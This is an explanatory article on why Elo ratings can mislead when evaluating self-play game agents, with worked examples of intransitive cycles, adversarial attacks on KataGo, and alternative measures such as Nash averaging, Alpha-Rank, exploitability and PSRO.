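The evaluation took 1,326,300 games. The ten best checkpoints from each recipe met in a round robin with 500 games per pair. The top 20 of those 50 agents then played a second round robin with 2,000 games per pair. Ananda Kumar ranked the agents by Bradley-Terry rating and also by the number of opponents they beat:

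| Tournament | Agent | Games won | Rank by rating | Opponents beaten | Rank by opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents | Mixed | 58.5% | 1 | 38 of 49 | 8 |
| 50 agents | Single-algorithm | 57.0% | 2 | 47 of 49 | 1 |
| Top 20 | Mixed | 53.9% | 2 | 8 of 19 | 9 |
| Top 20 | Single-algorithm | 54.5% | 1 | 19 of 19 | 1 |

The mixed agent won by large margins against some opponents and lost narrowly to others. Among the 50 agents, it won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, while the single-algorithm agent's win rates ranged from 49% to 70%. A trainer who kept only the top-rated agent would have kept one that loses to most of its closest rivals. In the second tournament, though, it still won 46% of the games in the matches it lost.

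The ratings also misordered some pairs of agents. In 26 of the 190 pairs among the top 20 agents, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. If every pair had been evenly matched, chance would have produced only about five such results, so most of the 26 are real. They don't prove there were cycles, because Elo can also misorder a transitive group.

The evidence for cycles is weaker. In the first tournament, 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents were cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Coin flips would give 25%. The same 20 agents played four times as many games per pair in the second tournament, and the cycles there can be counted from their win–loss records. Every trio without a cycle has exactly one agent that beat both others, so the records give the number of those trios. The remaining 105 of the 1,140 trios, or 9%, are cycles. More than a third of the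 original cycles were therefore probably noise. Some of the remaining ones may be too, because the margin of error is still about two percentage points.

### Good inside the population, good outside it

Ananda Kumar also tested the top 20 agents against a player that moves at random, a rule-based bot and two language models. The fixed-opponent recipe did best against all four. The language models won 7.3% of their games against that recipe's three agents and 14.8% against the mixed recipe's agents. But the same three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the tournament among the top 20, which ranked agents by how many opponents they beat.

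Across all 20 agents, the correlation between rank in the tournament and rank against the language models was −0.12 when Ananda Kumar ranked by opponents beaten and −0.28 when he ranked by rating. With 20 agents, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than about 0.44 in either direction. So the ratings did not predict results against the language models, but there is no good evidence that higher-rated agents did worse. All 20 agents had qualified by having high ratings, which also makes a strong correlation less likely.

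These tests give little evidence about strong outsiders, because a recipe can get better at beating weak players without becoming harder for a strong one to beat. One of the language models won exactly half its games against the random player. The random player and the rule-based bot were also among the league's fixed opponents, so the fixed-opponent recipe had extra practice against two of the four outsiders.

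Each recipe also had only one random seed, and the three fixed-opponent agents are checkpoints from a single run. Another run of the same recipe might have ranked differently. This limits the conclusions about recipes but not those about ratings, because the 50 agents' results against each other were measured directly.

### A flat curve in a game of tag

The simulated robots that learned to play tag had the opposite problem. Their play went on changing for tens of thousands of rounds after their rating levelled off near 1,200. Hogg and colleagues had each checkpoint play 4,096 games, spread evenly over all earlier checkpoints. The pursuer began to win more often against earlier evaders around round 19,000. The evader improved against earlier pursuers between rounds 12,000 and 16,000, and again between 39,000 and 43,000.

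One neural network played both roles and had a single rating. A checkpoint that wins 60% of its games as pursuer and 40% as evader wins as many games overall as one that wins half its games in each role, so the rating can stay level while the balance between the roles shifts.

Hogg and colleagues read the flat curve as showing that later checkpoints were not uniformly stronger than earlier ones. The curve can't show whether the robots were cycling through strategies, and it gives no information about skills that matter only against opponents from outside the league.

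A flat curve is more informative if the opponent comes from outside training and never changes. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured its checkpoints against fixed settings of the chess program Stockfish. Over 9.2 hours of late training, the average rating was 2,373.7 in the first 14 measurements and 2,376.7 in the last 14. This is good evidence that the trained program had nearly stopped improving against Stockfish, although the paper treats it as a sign of diminishing returns, not as proof that no improvement was possible.

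Even a real plateau may depend on the training opponents. Ding found that the badminton agents seemed to level off later when they practised against a wider range of their earlier versions.

### Does Elo "accommodate" rock-paper-scissors?

Some researchers use Elo to choose which agents to keep. In *RoboPhD* (Borthwick and Ash, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that helps turn English questions into database queries. In each round, three versions answer the same 150 questions, drawn from five random databases. The version with the higher score wins each pairing, and Elo's rule updates the ratings with K = 32. The next round includes the latest winner, a newly written version, and one picked at random from the two highest-rated others.

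Borthwick and Ash write that Elo "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics", in which A beats B on one sample of databases, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third. Elo's rule can update ratings from such results, but no set of Elo ratings can represent the cycle.

Apart from ties, the three scores in one round can always be ranked, so a cycle can only appear over several rounds. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of sample. The versions finish in the order A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two rounds out of three. Every version's average score is 50%, so Elo rates them equally and predicts a 50% win rate in pairings where the actual rate is 67%.

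The ratings don't stay equal either. If all three versions start level and meet the samples in that order, the most recent winner has the top rating after each round. A leads B by 31 points after the first round, B leads A by 36 after the second, and C leads B by 10 after the third.

Many apparent cycles in this system could also be due to chance. Borthwick and Ash give an example in which one version scores 65% and another 62%. This counts as a full win for the first version, though on 150 questions the difference is only four or five answers.

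The programs improved despite this. On the test set of BIRD, a standard collection of database questions, the best evolved version scored 73.67%, against 72.16% for the simple starting version with the same language model. With a cheaper model, evolution raised accuracy on another BIRD set from 57.2% to 66.1%. These scores show that the whole process worked, but not that choosing competitors by Elo helped.

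### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

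The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. Go researchers call this a "cyclic" attack because of the shape of the stones, not because strategies beat each other in a cycle.

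More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not fix the weakness:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searches 10 million, a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

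The adversary is bad at Go. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a novice on the team beat it convincingly. That test was imperfect because the adversary planned its moves as if it were facing KataGo, but other people also beat it with novice-level play after the team put it on a public Go server.

No set of ratings can fit these results. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo puts it about 620 points above KataGo. The novice beats the adversary, so the novice would have to be rated higher still, yet KataGo would easily beat the novice. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model predicts few cycles among strong players, but this cycle includes one player near the top and two near the bottom.

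A human Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and used the same trick to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that should make a professional almost certain to win. KataGo's high rating against other programs did not reflect this weakness.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

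Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two more repairs. Each time, a newly trained adversary found a way through:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, with more practice against rings | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same network, against a new trick without rings | 91% | 512 |
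| KataGo of May 2024, with practice against both of those attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same defender, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| A transformer, a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. The nine-round defender also beat all the attackers it had trained against. In Miconi's terms, it had made historical progress, but its losses to the new attackers showed that its global progress was limited.

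Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent that only plays opponents with the same habits may never have to learn what a ring of stones means. They did not test this directly, but they showed that changing the network type isn't enough to fix the weakness. They also point to *ResTNet* (2024), a program that mixes the two network types and resists ring positions better, but is still vulnerable.

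The weakness may have outlasted these repairs. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, describes a livestream by Ke Jie, the champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. Ke said that people can now beat top programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. His remark isn't a controlled test, but it matches what the expert on Wang's team did.

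Another human success in 2026 is weaker evidence about cycles, because a win with a head start doesn't show that a human can beat KataGo on even terms. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in July with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game, as 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reported, but won the match, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

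### Hex, where the ratings behaved

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is the best counter-example. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 checkpoints. Each pair of agents played 1,024 games, with each agent playing each colour in half of them.

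A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones gave perfect play a rating of zero. Every other rating measures how far an agent is from perfection. The best agents broke even with MoHex over 128 games. As computing increased, ratings rose smoothly from random play towards zero, and in the rising part of the curve, ten times as much computing added about 500 points on every board size. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted performance on the larger ones.

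Jones describes the result as a player with twice the computing power winning about two thirds of the games. He compares it with a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with x units beats a player with y units with probability x/(x + y). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the toy game has no cycles and Elo describes it perfectly. In the toy game, ten times the computing power is worth 400 Elo points, so real Hex is close to the toy game but not identical.

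Jones warns that Elo assumes transitivity, and a smooth trend in average ratings doesn't prove that the ratings fit every pair of agents. Czarnecki and colleagues found cyclic competition among medium-strength players of 3×3 Hex. The anchor gives more reassurance about the top of the scale, because a perfect player can't lose a pair of games in which each side goes first once. But an agent that breaks even with MoHex isn't necessarily perfect. It could still blunder in positions that MoHex never leads it into, as KataGo does with ring-shaped groups of stones.

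### Noise, drift, narrow pools and cycles

More games reduce noise. When a system updates ratings after every game, K also matters, because it determines how many recent games the rating reflects. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent with 14,613 other players of an online strategy game. For the same games, the lower limit on the agent's lead was +66 points with K = 10, −7 with K = 20 and −102 with K = 40, so the lead was clear only with the smallest K.

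Drift, which stretches the Elo scale, builds up when each new agent plays only its predecessor, and more games on the same schedule don't remove it. Keeping only the agents that beat their predecessors makes it worse. For example, if a trainer accepts a new agent only when it wins at least 55% of 400 games against the old one, an agent that is no better will pass by luck about one time in 40, and each such pass adds at least 35 Elo points.

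A program can improve even while its ratings drift. Leela Zero, another Go program, was rated only on matches against its previous best version. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that these ratings were inflated, but tests against fixed opponents showed real improvement. The twelve checkpoints that circle for ever would show the same kind of rise without any improvement. *SAI* (2019) matched each new network against versions up to 12 generations away to get better estimates. KataGo's training site also warns that its ratings may be "mildly inflated", because its networks only play each other.

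Ratings from a narrow pool of opponents can be accurate within that pool but not apply outside it, and they may change when the pool does. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly depending on which other agents were evaluated with them, so it uses win rates as its main measure. More games within the pool can't reveal an opponent like the ring attacker, which has to come from outside.

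Cycles remain even when everyone has played everyone often enough, but they can be hard to distinguish from other reasons Elo's formula fits badly. Coulom and Wu (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, discussed a server where Go programs play each other. A recalculation meant to remove drift had barely changed the ratings of some old programs, and Coulom concluded that the Elo model was "too wrong for this data". The cause could be cycles, or a transitive order that doesn't fit the formula. The Go circle is much clearer evidence of intransitivity, because no transitive order could produce it.

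## Which measures can show progress when one rating cannot?

Several newer scoring methods can separate a training run that improves from one that goes round in circles. Each needs more games than Elo or gives up something that Elo provides. One small table of win rates shows how they differ. Rock, paper and scissors are now three trained agents that usually beat each other in the familiar circle, and a fourth agent, the novice, usually loses to all of them:

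| Win rate of row against column | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | – | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| **Paper** | 90% | – | 10% | 90% |
| **Scissors** | 10% | 90% | – | 90% |
| **Novice** | 10% | 10% | 10% | – |

In a round robin, all three trained agents rate 382 Elo points above the novice. These ratings correctly show that training has improved on the novice and that none of the three is better overall than the others. But Elo wrongly predicts even matches between the three, and adding a second copy of scissors to the round robin would put rock about 130 points above paper.

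### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, keeps each agent's rating r and adds a pair of coordinates (c, d), which we can draw as an arrow. Balduzzi and colleagues set the log-odds that agent 1 beats agent 2 at

(r₁ − r₂) + (c₁d₂ − d₁c₂).

The second bracket is the disc game, in which each agent beats those whose arrows point up to half a turn ahead of its own. The formula reproduces all six results in our table if the three trained agents have equal ratings and arrows of equal length, a third of a turn apart, and the novice has an arrow of length zero. This doesn't test the formula, because it has twelve adjustable numbers. The fit to the AlphaGo programs and Zen was a better test, with eight players and 28 pairings. For the three players that formed a circle, mElo predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%, and the actual rates were 70%, 100% and 60%.

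The numbers are hard to interpret. Turning every arrow by the same angle changes no prediction, so two people who fit the same games can get different arrows. The ratings can change too: if we slide all four arrowheads by (0, 1) and adjust the ratings to compensate, rock's rating becomes 105 Elo points and paper's and scissors' become 520, while the novice stays at zero and every predicted win rate stays the same. Balduzzi and colleagues rule out such shifts by requiring the arrows to balance around the centre. According to *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026), nothing in the game-by-game update keeps the ratings and the circular part separate. The practical advice is to compare the predicted win rates and ignore the coordinates.

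The update can also go wrong. Each game moves an agent's arrow by a multiple of its opponent's arrow, so arrows that all start at length zero never move. Random starting arrows solve this problem. The guide also simulates two players with short arrows, a true win rate of 60% and a large step size of 0.9. The arrows shrink towards zero, and the predicted win rate drifts to 50%. Dividing each step by the size of the two arrows prevents this.

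An mElo fit doesn't need every pairing, but it can't detect a cycle if the matches that would reveal it were never played. For example, if checkpoints play only their neighbours, ordinary ratings already fit every result exactly. Copies of an agent can also distort mElo, as Lanctot and colleagues point out.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, solves the problem of copies:

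1. Convert every win rate into a lead, measured in log-odds or Elo points.
2. Treat the leads as the payoffs of a game in which two people each pick an agent to play for them.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of that game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average lead against the equilibrium mixture.

In our table, the equilibrium puts a weight of one third on each of rock, paper and scissors. All three score 0 and the novice scores −382. If we add a second copy of scissors, the two copies split the one-third weight and no score changes.

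This gives a useful curve when applied to checkpoints. In a run where each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, the equilibrium consists only of the last checkpoint, and every other checkpoint's score is the margin by which it loses to the last one. In the run of twelve checkpoints that repeat every three, all twelve score 0. The best score is always 0, so scores from separate runs aren't comparable. A trainer can compare two runs by playing their equilibrium mixtures against each other. Some league methods also use the result as a training target.

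A score of 0 means that an agent belongs to a team that nobody in the table can beat on average. An agent can score 0 without being good at the game. KataGo beats a human novice, the novice beats the ring attacker, and the ring attacker beats KataGo. Nash averaging over those three gives each of them 0, so a superhuman program scores the same as a beginner.

### Small changes and sudden jumps

The strongest objection to Nash averaging is that its scores can change abruptly. Suppose more training improves rock until its games against paper are nearly even, and nothing else changes:

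| Rock's win rate against paper | Equilibrium | Paper's score | Scissors' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Rock 49.5%, paper 49.5%, scissors 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | Rock 100% | −7 | −382 |

At 49% there is still a cycle, so scissors ties for first place. At 51% rock beats everyone, and scissors falls to a tie with the novice. It takes about 9,600 games to distinguish 51% from an even score, so in most tournaments chance would decide which row applies.

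Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps, but prove that the choice of team is safer than the scores. If the true rate is 49% and we wrongly pick rock alone, the best opponent has a lead of only 7 points. The jump is therefore tolerable when choosing an agent to deploy, but not when plotting progress.

The maximal lottery, from voting theory, is closely related to Nash averaging but uses the difference between the shares of wins and losses as the payoff instead of log-odds. Like Nash averaging, it can change abruptly when the data change slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models. English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish-speaking voters' preferences form a cycle. When the English-speaking share of the votes passes 50%, model 1's share of the lottery jumps from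 50% to 100%.

Their remedy, the robust lottery, is the mixture with the best guaranteed result over a range of plausible tables. If all we know is that rock beats paper between 49% and 51% of the time, the robust lottery is about 99% rock and 1% scissors. It wins at least 49.5% of its games on average against any opponent, whichever table is true. The lottery stays the same if our best estimate moves within that range.

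In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) instead subtract a penalty for lopsided mixtures. The equilibrium is then unique and can't move by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the table. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, rock's share rises only from 55% to 56% as its win rate against paper goes from 49% to 51%. But an opponent who always picks rock beats this mixture 57% of the time. Copies of an agent also affect the equilibrium again, because splitting the agent's probability between two copies reduces the penalty.

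### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank comes straight from evolutionary game theory. Imagine a population of m members who all play the same strategy. Now and then one member tries another, and the newcomer either dies out or takes over. In the model that Rowland and colleagues describe, a newcomer with a payoff advantage of x takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αx)) / (1 − e^(−αmx)),

where α sets how strongly payoffs affect survival. With m = 50 and α = 1, a newcomer who wins 90% of its games against the residents takes over 55% of the time. One who wins 10% almost never does.

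The population then moves from strategy to strategy, and an agent's score is the share of time the population spends on that agent. In our table, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Any of the three can replace the novice, but the novice replaces none of them. Rock, paper and scissors therefore score one third each, and the novice scores zero.

Adding a copy of a strategy does affect this score. With a second scissors, twice as many newcomers can displace paper, so the population switches away from paper twice as fast. Paper's share falls to 20% and rock's rises to 40%.

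Researchers usually make α very large, and then only the winner of each comparison matters, not the margin. Close results therefore take many games to settle. Rowland and colleagues calculate how many games guarantee the right answer when any two agents' results against the same opponent differ by more than some minimum. For 20 agents and a minimum gap of five percentage points, I get about 8,300 games per pairing at 95% confidence, or 1.6 million in all. That count is cautious, and they also propose a method that needs fewer games because it continues only the comparisons still in doubt. But no such method is certain to finish if two results are exactly equal. In our table, rock and paper both beat the novice 90% of the time, so the method could go on comparing them forever.

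Alpha-Rank has an advantage over Nash averaging in games with more than two players, where a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute and there may be many of them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used Alpha-Rank to compare 16 game-playing algorithms. These can be seated in a four-player game in 65,536 ways, or 3,876 if the seat order doesn't matter, so filling in the table of results takes most of the computation.

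### Ordinal ratings and votes

A rating can also be used only to put agents in the right order, without predicting win rates. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that when there are no ties, a set of agents is transitive exactly when each agent can be given a score so that the winner of every pairing has the higher one. Its method for finding these scores compresses the results so that narrow and wide wins count almost equally, then fits Elo ratings. In the earlier example, Elo ranked a player with one big win above a player who narrowly beat both others. After compression, the player who beat both others has two wins, the player with the big win has one and the third has none, so Elo orders them correctly.

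No such score exists for our table, because of the circle. Vadori and Savani handle mixed cases by training a neural network to separate a ranking from the circular parts, matching who beats whom before trying to match the margins. They also show that mElo's rating part can put transitive players in the wrong order, and that a related method can split a fully transitive table into circular parts alone. A trainer could therefore find cycles that aren't there.

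Voting methods also start from who beats whom. Lanctot and colleagues treat each game as a vote for its winner and apply rules from the theory of elections:

- Copeland's method counts the opponents that each agent beats, with half a point for a tie. Ananda Kumar's second ranking of the card-game agents was almost the same thing.
- Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise results from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a circle.
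- Iterative maximal lotteries sorts the agents into groups as Nash clustering does, but with the maximal lottery as the equilibrium.

Applied to our table, the last method puts rock, paper and scissors in the first group and the novice in the second. Ranked pairs always breaks a circle by ignoring its weakest win. If paper beats rock 91% of the time, rock beats scissors 90% and scissors beats paper 89%, it ignores the 89% result and ranks them paper, rock, scissors, novice, which hides the circle.

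All three methods put an agent that beats every other agent first, which Elo doesn't guarantee. They differ in how they treat copies:

| Method | Rock, paper and scissors | Novice | With a second scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 382 each | 0 | Rock 130 points above paper |
| Nash averaging | 0 each | −382 | No change |
| Alpha-Rank | 33% each | 0% | Rock 40%, paper 20%, each scissors 20% |
| Copeland | 2 wins each | 0 wins | Rock 3, each scissors 2.5, paper 2 |
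| Maximal lottery | 33% each | 0% | The two scissors share 33% |

The choice of ranking method matters little when the results are transitive. *Game Arena* (2026) ranked language models on 31,472 games of Werewolf. The results had no cycles, and Elo, Copeland's method and ranked pairs all gave the same order. The choice mattered more in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which describes a contest between agents that had to cooperate as well as compete. The voting methods agreed on a leading contender, but the agent that came second by iterative maximal lotteries came sixth by Copeland's method.

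### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, where its ratings don't change when copies of a strategy are added. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this property to games with any number of players and any payoffs. The method uses a joint plan that tells every player what to do, possibly with some coordination. A strategy's rating is how much a player would gain by ignoring the plan and committing to that strategy, and it is never above zero. The method finds the plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain, and repeats the search for the rest.

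In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings give the same scores as Nash averaging, apart from a constant. Our three trained agents tie again, with the novice behind them. The method is therefore useful mainly for games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum. Marris and colleagues tested it by repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter of a small population with random newcomers. In a zero-sum game, rating by average payoff and by deviation rating both brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a game that wasn't zero-sum, only deviation ratings did.

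### Checks that need no new rating

Every method so far processes a table of results, and a trainer can also read the table directly. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, and each pairing needs 500 games:

| Check | Pairings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint against every other | 190 | 95,000 games |
| The latest checkpoint against all earlier ones | 19 | 9,500 games |
| Every checkpoint against four outside opponents | 80 | 40,000 games |
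| A fresh opponent trained against the latest checkpoint | 1 | One training run and 500 games |

The full table requires the most games, and the number grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints it would take about 2.5 million games. It is still practical for many simple games. Ananda Kumar used 57,000 games to compare the 20 checkpoints of each recipe at 300 games per pairing, and the whole evaluation took about a tenth as many games as the ten training runs. With the checkpoints listed by age, steady progress appears as wins for the newer checkpoint everywhere, and a repeating cycle appears as alternating bands of wins and losses.

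Each checkpoint can be measured by its worst result against any earlier checkpoint. Suppose our four agents were saved in the order novice, rock, paper, scissors. The worst result is 90% for both rock and paper, but only 10% for scissors, which loses to rock. Ratings fitted only to games between neighbouring checkpoints would rise by 382 points at every step.

Noise makes an agent's worst result against its predecessors look too low, because the minimum tends to come from an unlucky match. If an agent truly beats each of 20 predecessors 60% of the time, its worst result with 100 games against each will be about 51%. Replaying the worst few pairings with fresh games corrects this. Limiting the opponents to predecessors also matters, because against all the others in the table, every agent, including the novice, has a worst result of 10%.

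Fixed outside opponents make results comparable across runs, but the results depend largely on which opponent is chosen. If the opponent is the novice, rock, paper and scissors all score 90%. If the opponent plays like paper, scissors scores 90% and rock 10%. A varied set of opponents, such as the 317 human-written warriors in the Core War experiment, is much safer. Strong opponents can also be slow. Ananda Kumar played only 200 games per pairing against the language models, compared with 1,000 against the random player and the rule-based bot.

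### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Rating methods and checkpoint tables reflect only the opponents they are given. If a trainer never saves a scissors checkpoint, the table contains only rock, paper and the novice, and every method above ranks paper first. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that "garbage in, garbage out" applies to Nash averaging.

Exploitability can show progress that a single rating misses. To measure it, we freeze an agent, train a new opponent solely to beat it, and record how much the opponent wins. An opponent trained against paper would learn to play scissors. The best opponent only breaks even against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so exploitability also shows when a mixture of checkpoints is safer than any one of them. However, it can't rank the four agents, since the best opponent beats each of them 90% of the time, so we also need a measure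 of average strength.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through every position the game can reach, which is impossible for large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent that searches ahead and measured how well it could exploit the agent. In small games their estimates approached the exact value, and in large games their method learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent. Each agent tested requires roughly one training run, so trainers can rarely use the method on every checkpoint. The opponent also has to be trained anew for each agent, as the attempts to repair KataGo showed.

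In games with more than two players, low exploitability does not guarantee strong play. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives the example of agents that all make prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates. Nobody could exploit such agents, but they might still play badly against normal opponents.

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, because a better exploiter might win more. The Diplomacy researchers therefore tried two kinds of exploiter against each agent and also reported the best one they found. A high win rate for the exploiter proves that the agent has a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the exploiter learned badly, or that it overlooks the same strategies as the agent because the same method trained both.

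## Do leagues and growing populations break the cycles?

Training against a well-chosen group of opponents largely stops an agent from losing to its own earlier versions. It is much less effective against new opponents trained to find a weakness, and it takes a lot of compute. The league that produced AlphaStar used three quarters of its training chips on agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. The methods below differ mainly in which opponents each agent faces.

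### Which past selves to play

The simplest method is fictitious self-play, which applies George Brown's rule by drawing each opponent at random from all the saved checkpoints. After a while, the agent beats most of its old checkpoints almost every time and learns very little from them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on AlphaStar, therefore used prioritised sampling. If x is agent A's win rate against opponent B, then

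chance of drawing B = f(x) / (the sum of f over all the opponents in the pool).

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest, more strongly for larger p. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about A's own strength. Suppose the pool has ten checkpoints, and A beats eight of them 99% of the time, one 60% of the time and one only 5% of the time. A's games then divide as follows:

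| Weighting | Eight easy opponents together | The 60% opponent | The 5% opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 − x | 6% | 28% | 66% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.1% | 15% | 85% |
| x(1 − x) | 22% | 65% | 13% |

Favouring hard opponents also changes the agent's objective. Suppose agent A always beats 99 of its 100 opponents and always loses to the other, which has a trick A can't counter. Under equal sampling, A wins 99% of its games, so learning to counter the trick would raise its win rate by at most one percentage point. With the weighting 1 − x, where x is A's probability of beating an opponent, A plays that one opponent in every game until it starts to win. But games against a much stronger opponent can be as uninformative as games against a weak one, so Vinyals and colleagues switched to x(1 − x) for agents that were struggling.

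Prioritised sampling doesn't break a cycle if each agent can play only one pure strategy. Suppose the pool is rock, paper and scissors, the current agent plays rock, and a tie counts as half a win. With p = 2, the agent meets paper in 80% of its games, rock in 20% and scissors in none, so its best response is scissors. The scissors agent then mostly meets rock and switches to paper, and the paper agent mostly meets scissors and switches to rock. The agents still cycle, but in the opposite direction from self-play. A neural network can escape the cycle because it outputs probabilities, which let a single agent learn to mix its throws.

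Ding's badminton agents provide some evidence for sampling opponents widely. For the first 3 million training steps, they mostly played recent checkpoints. Training then split into two branches. The first continued the same way, while the second drew 70% of its opponents from the whole history (with more weight on later checkpoints), 20% from its newest checkpoints and 10% from scripted players. Averaged over five random seeds, the first branch levelled off at around 3 million steps and the second at 5 to 6 million.

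Five seeds make this better evidence than a single run, but the ratings came from matches against the same kind of saved checkpoints that the wider branch had practised against. The wider branch also met twice as many scripted opponents, so the range of checkpoints wasn't the only difference. Training against a longer history also reduced the number of cycles in the Core War experiment. The choice of pool can involve a trade-off, since the card-game agents that practised most against fixed opponents did best against outsiders but poorly within their own population.

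### Policy-space response oracles

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. An oracle here is any training procedure that produces an approximate best response. In the standard version, PSRO works as follows:

1. Start with a population of one agent.
2. Play the agents against each other to fill in the payoff matrix.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of that matrix, which is a mixture of the agents.
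4. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new agent to the population and go back to step 2. Stop when no new agent can beat the mixture on average.

Here is PSRO on rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock:

| Stage | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rock | All rock | Paper |
| After round 1 | Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors |
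| After round 2 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None wins on average |

After round 1, the equilibrium is all paper because paper beats the only other agent, rock. PSRO therefore trains scissors next, and so far it has trained the same agents as self-play. Self-play would now train against scissors alone and go back to rock, but PSRO trains against an equal mixture of all three, finds nothing that beats it, and stops.

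PSRO also reaches the right mixture when the stakes are unequal. If the stake doubles when rock meets scissors, two rounds still produce the same three agents, and step 3 gives the correct mixture of one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Fictitious play approaches the equilibrium only gradually.

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes all these methods as versions of one loop that differ in step 3. The loop is self-play if all the weight goes on the newest agent, and fictitious play if every agent gets equal weight.

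Stopping at step 5 can leave a population that is hard to beat but isn't good at beating others. In the disc game, suppose the population has three agents spaced equally around the centre, each a tenth of the way to the rim. Their equal mixture averages to the centre, which no agent can beat, so PSRO stops. Against an opponent on the rim, these agents can score at most 0.1, while an agent on the rim could score up to 1. If scores are log-odds, those are win rates of 52.5% and 73%.

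### A target for the whole population

In a cyclic game, no agent is better than all the others, so training a better agent isn't a clear goal. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore compare populations of agents. Suppose two people each own a population, and each chooses a mixture of their own agents to play for them. Relative population performance is the first person's average score when both choose as well as possible.

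In the PSRO run on rock-paper-scissors, this measure improves every round. Against an opponent who owns all three throws:

| Population | Best mixture | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | All rock | −1 |
| Rock, paper | One third rock, two thirds paper | −1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 |

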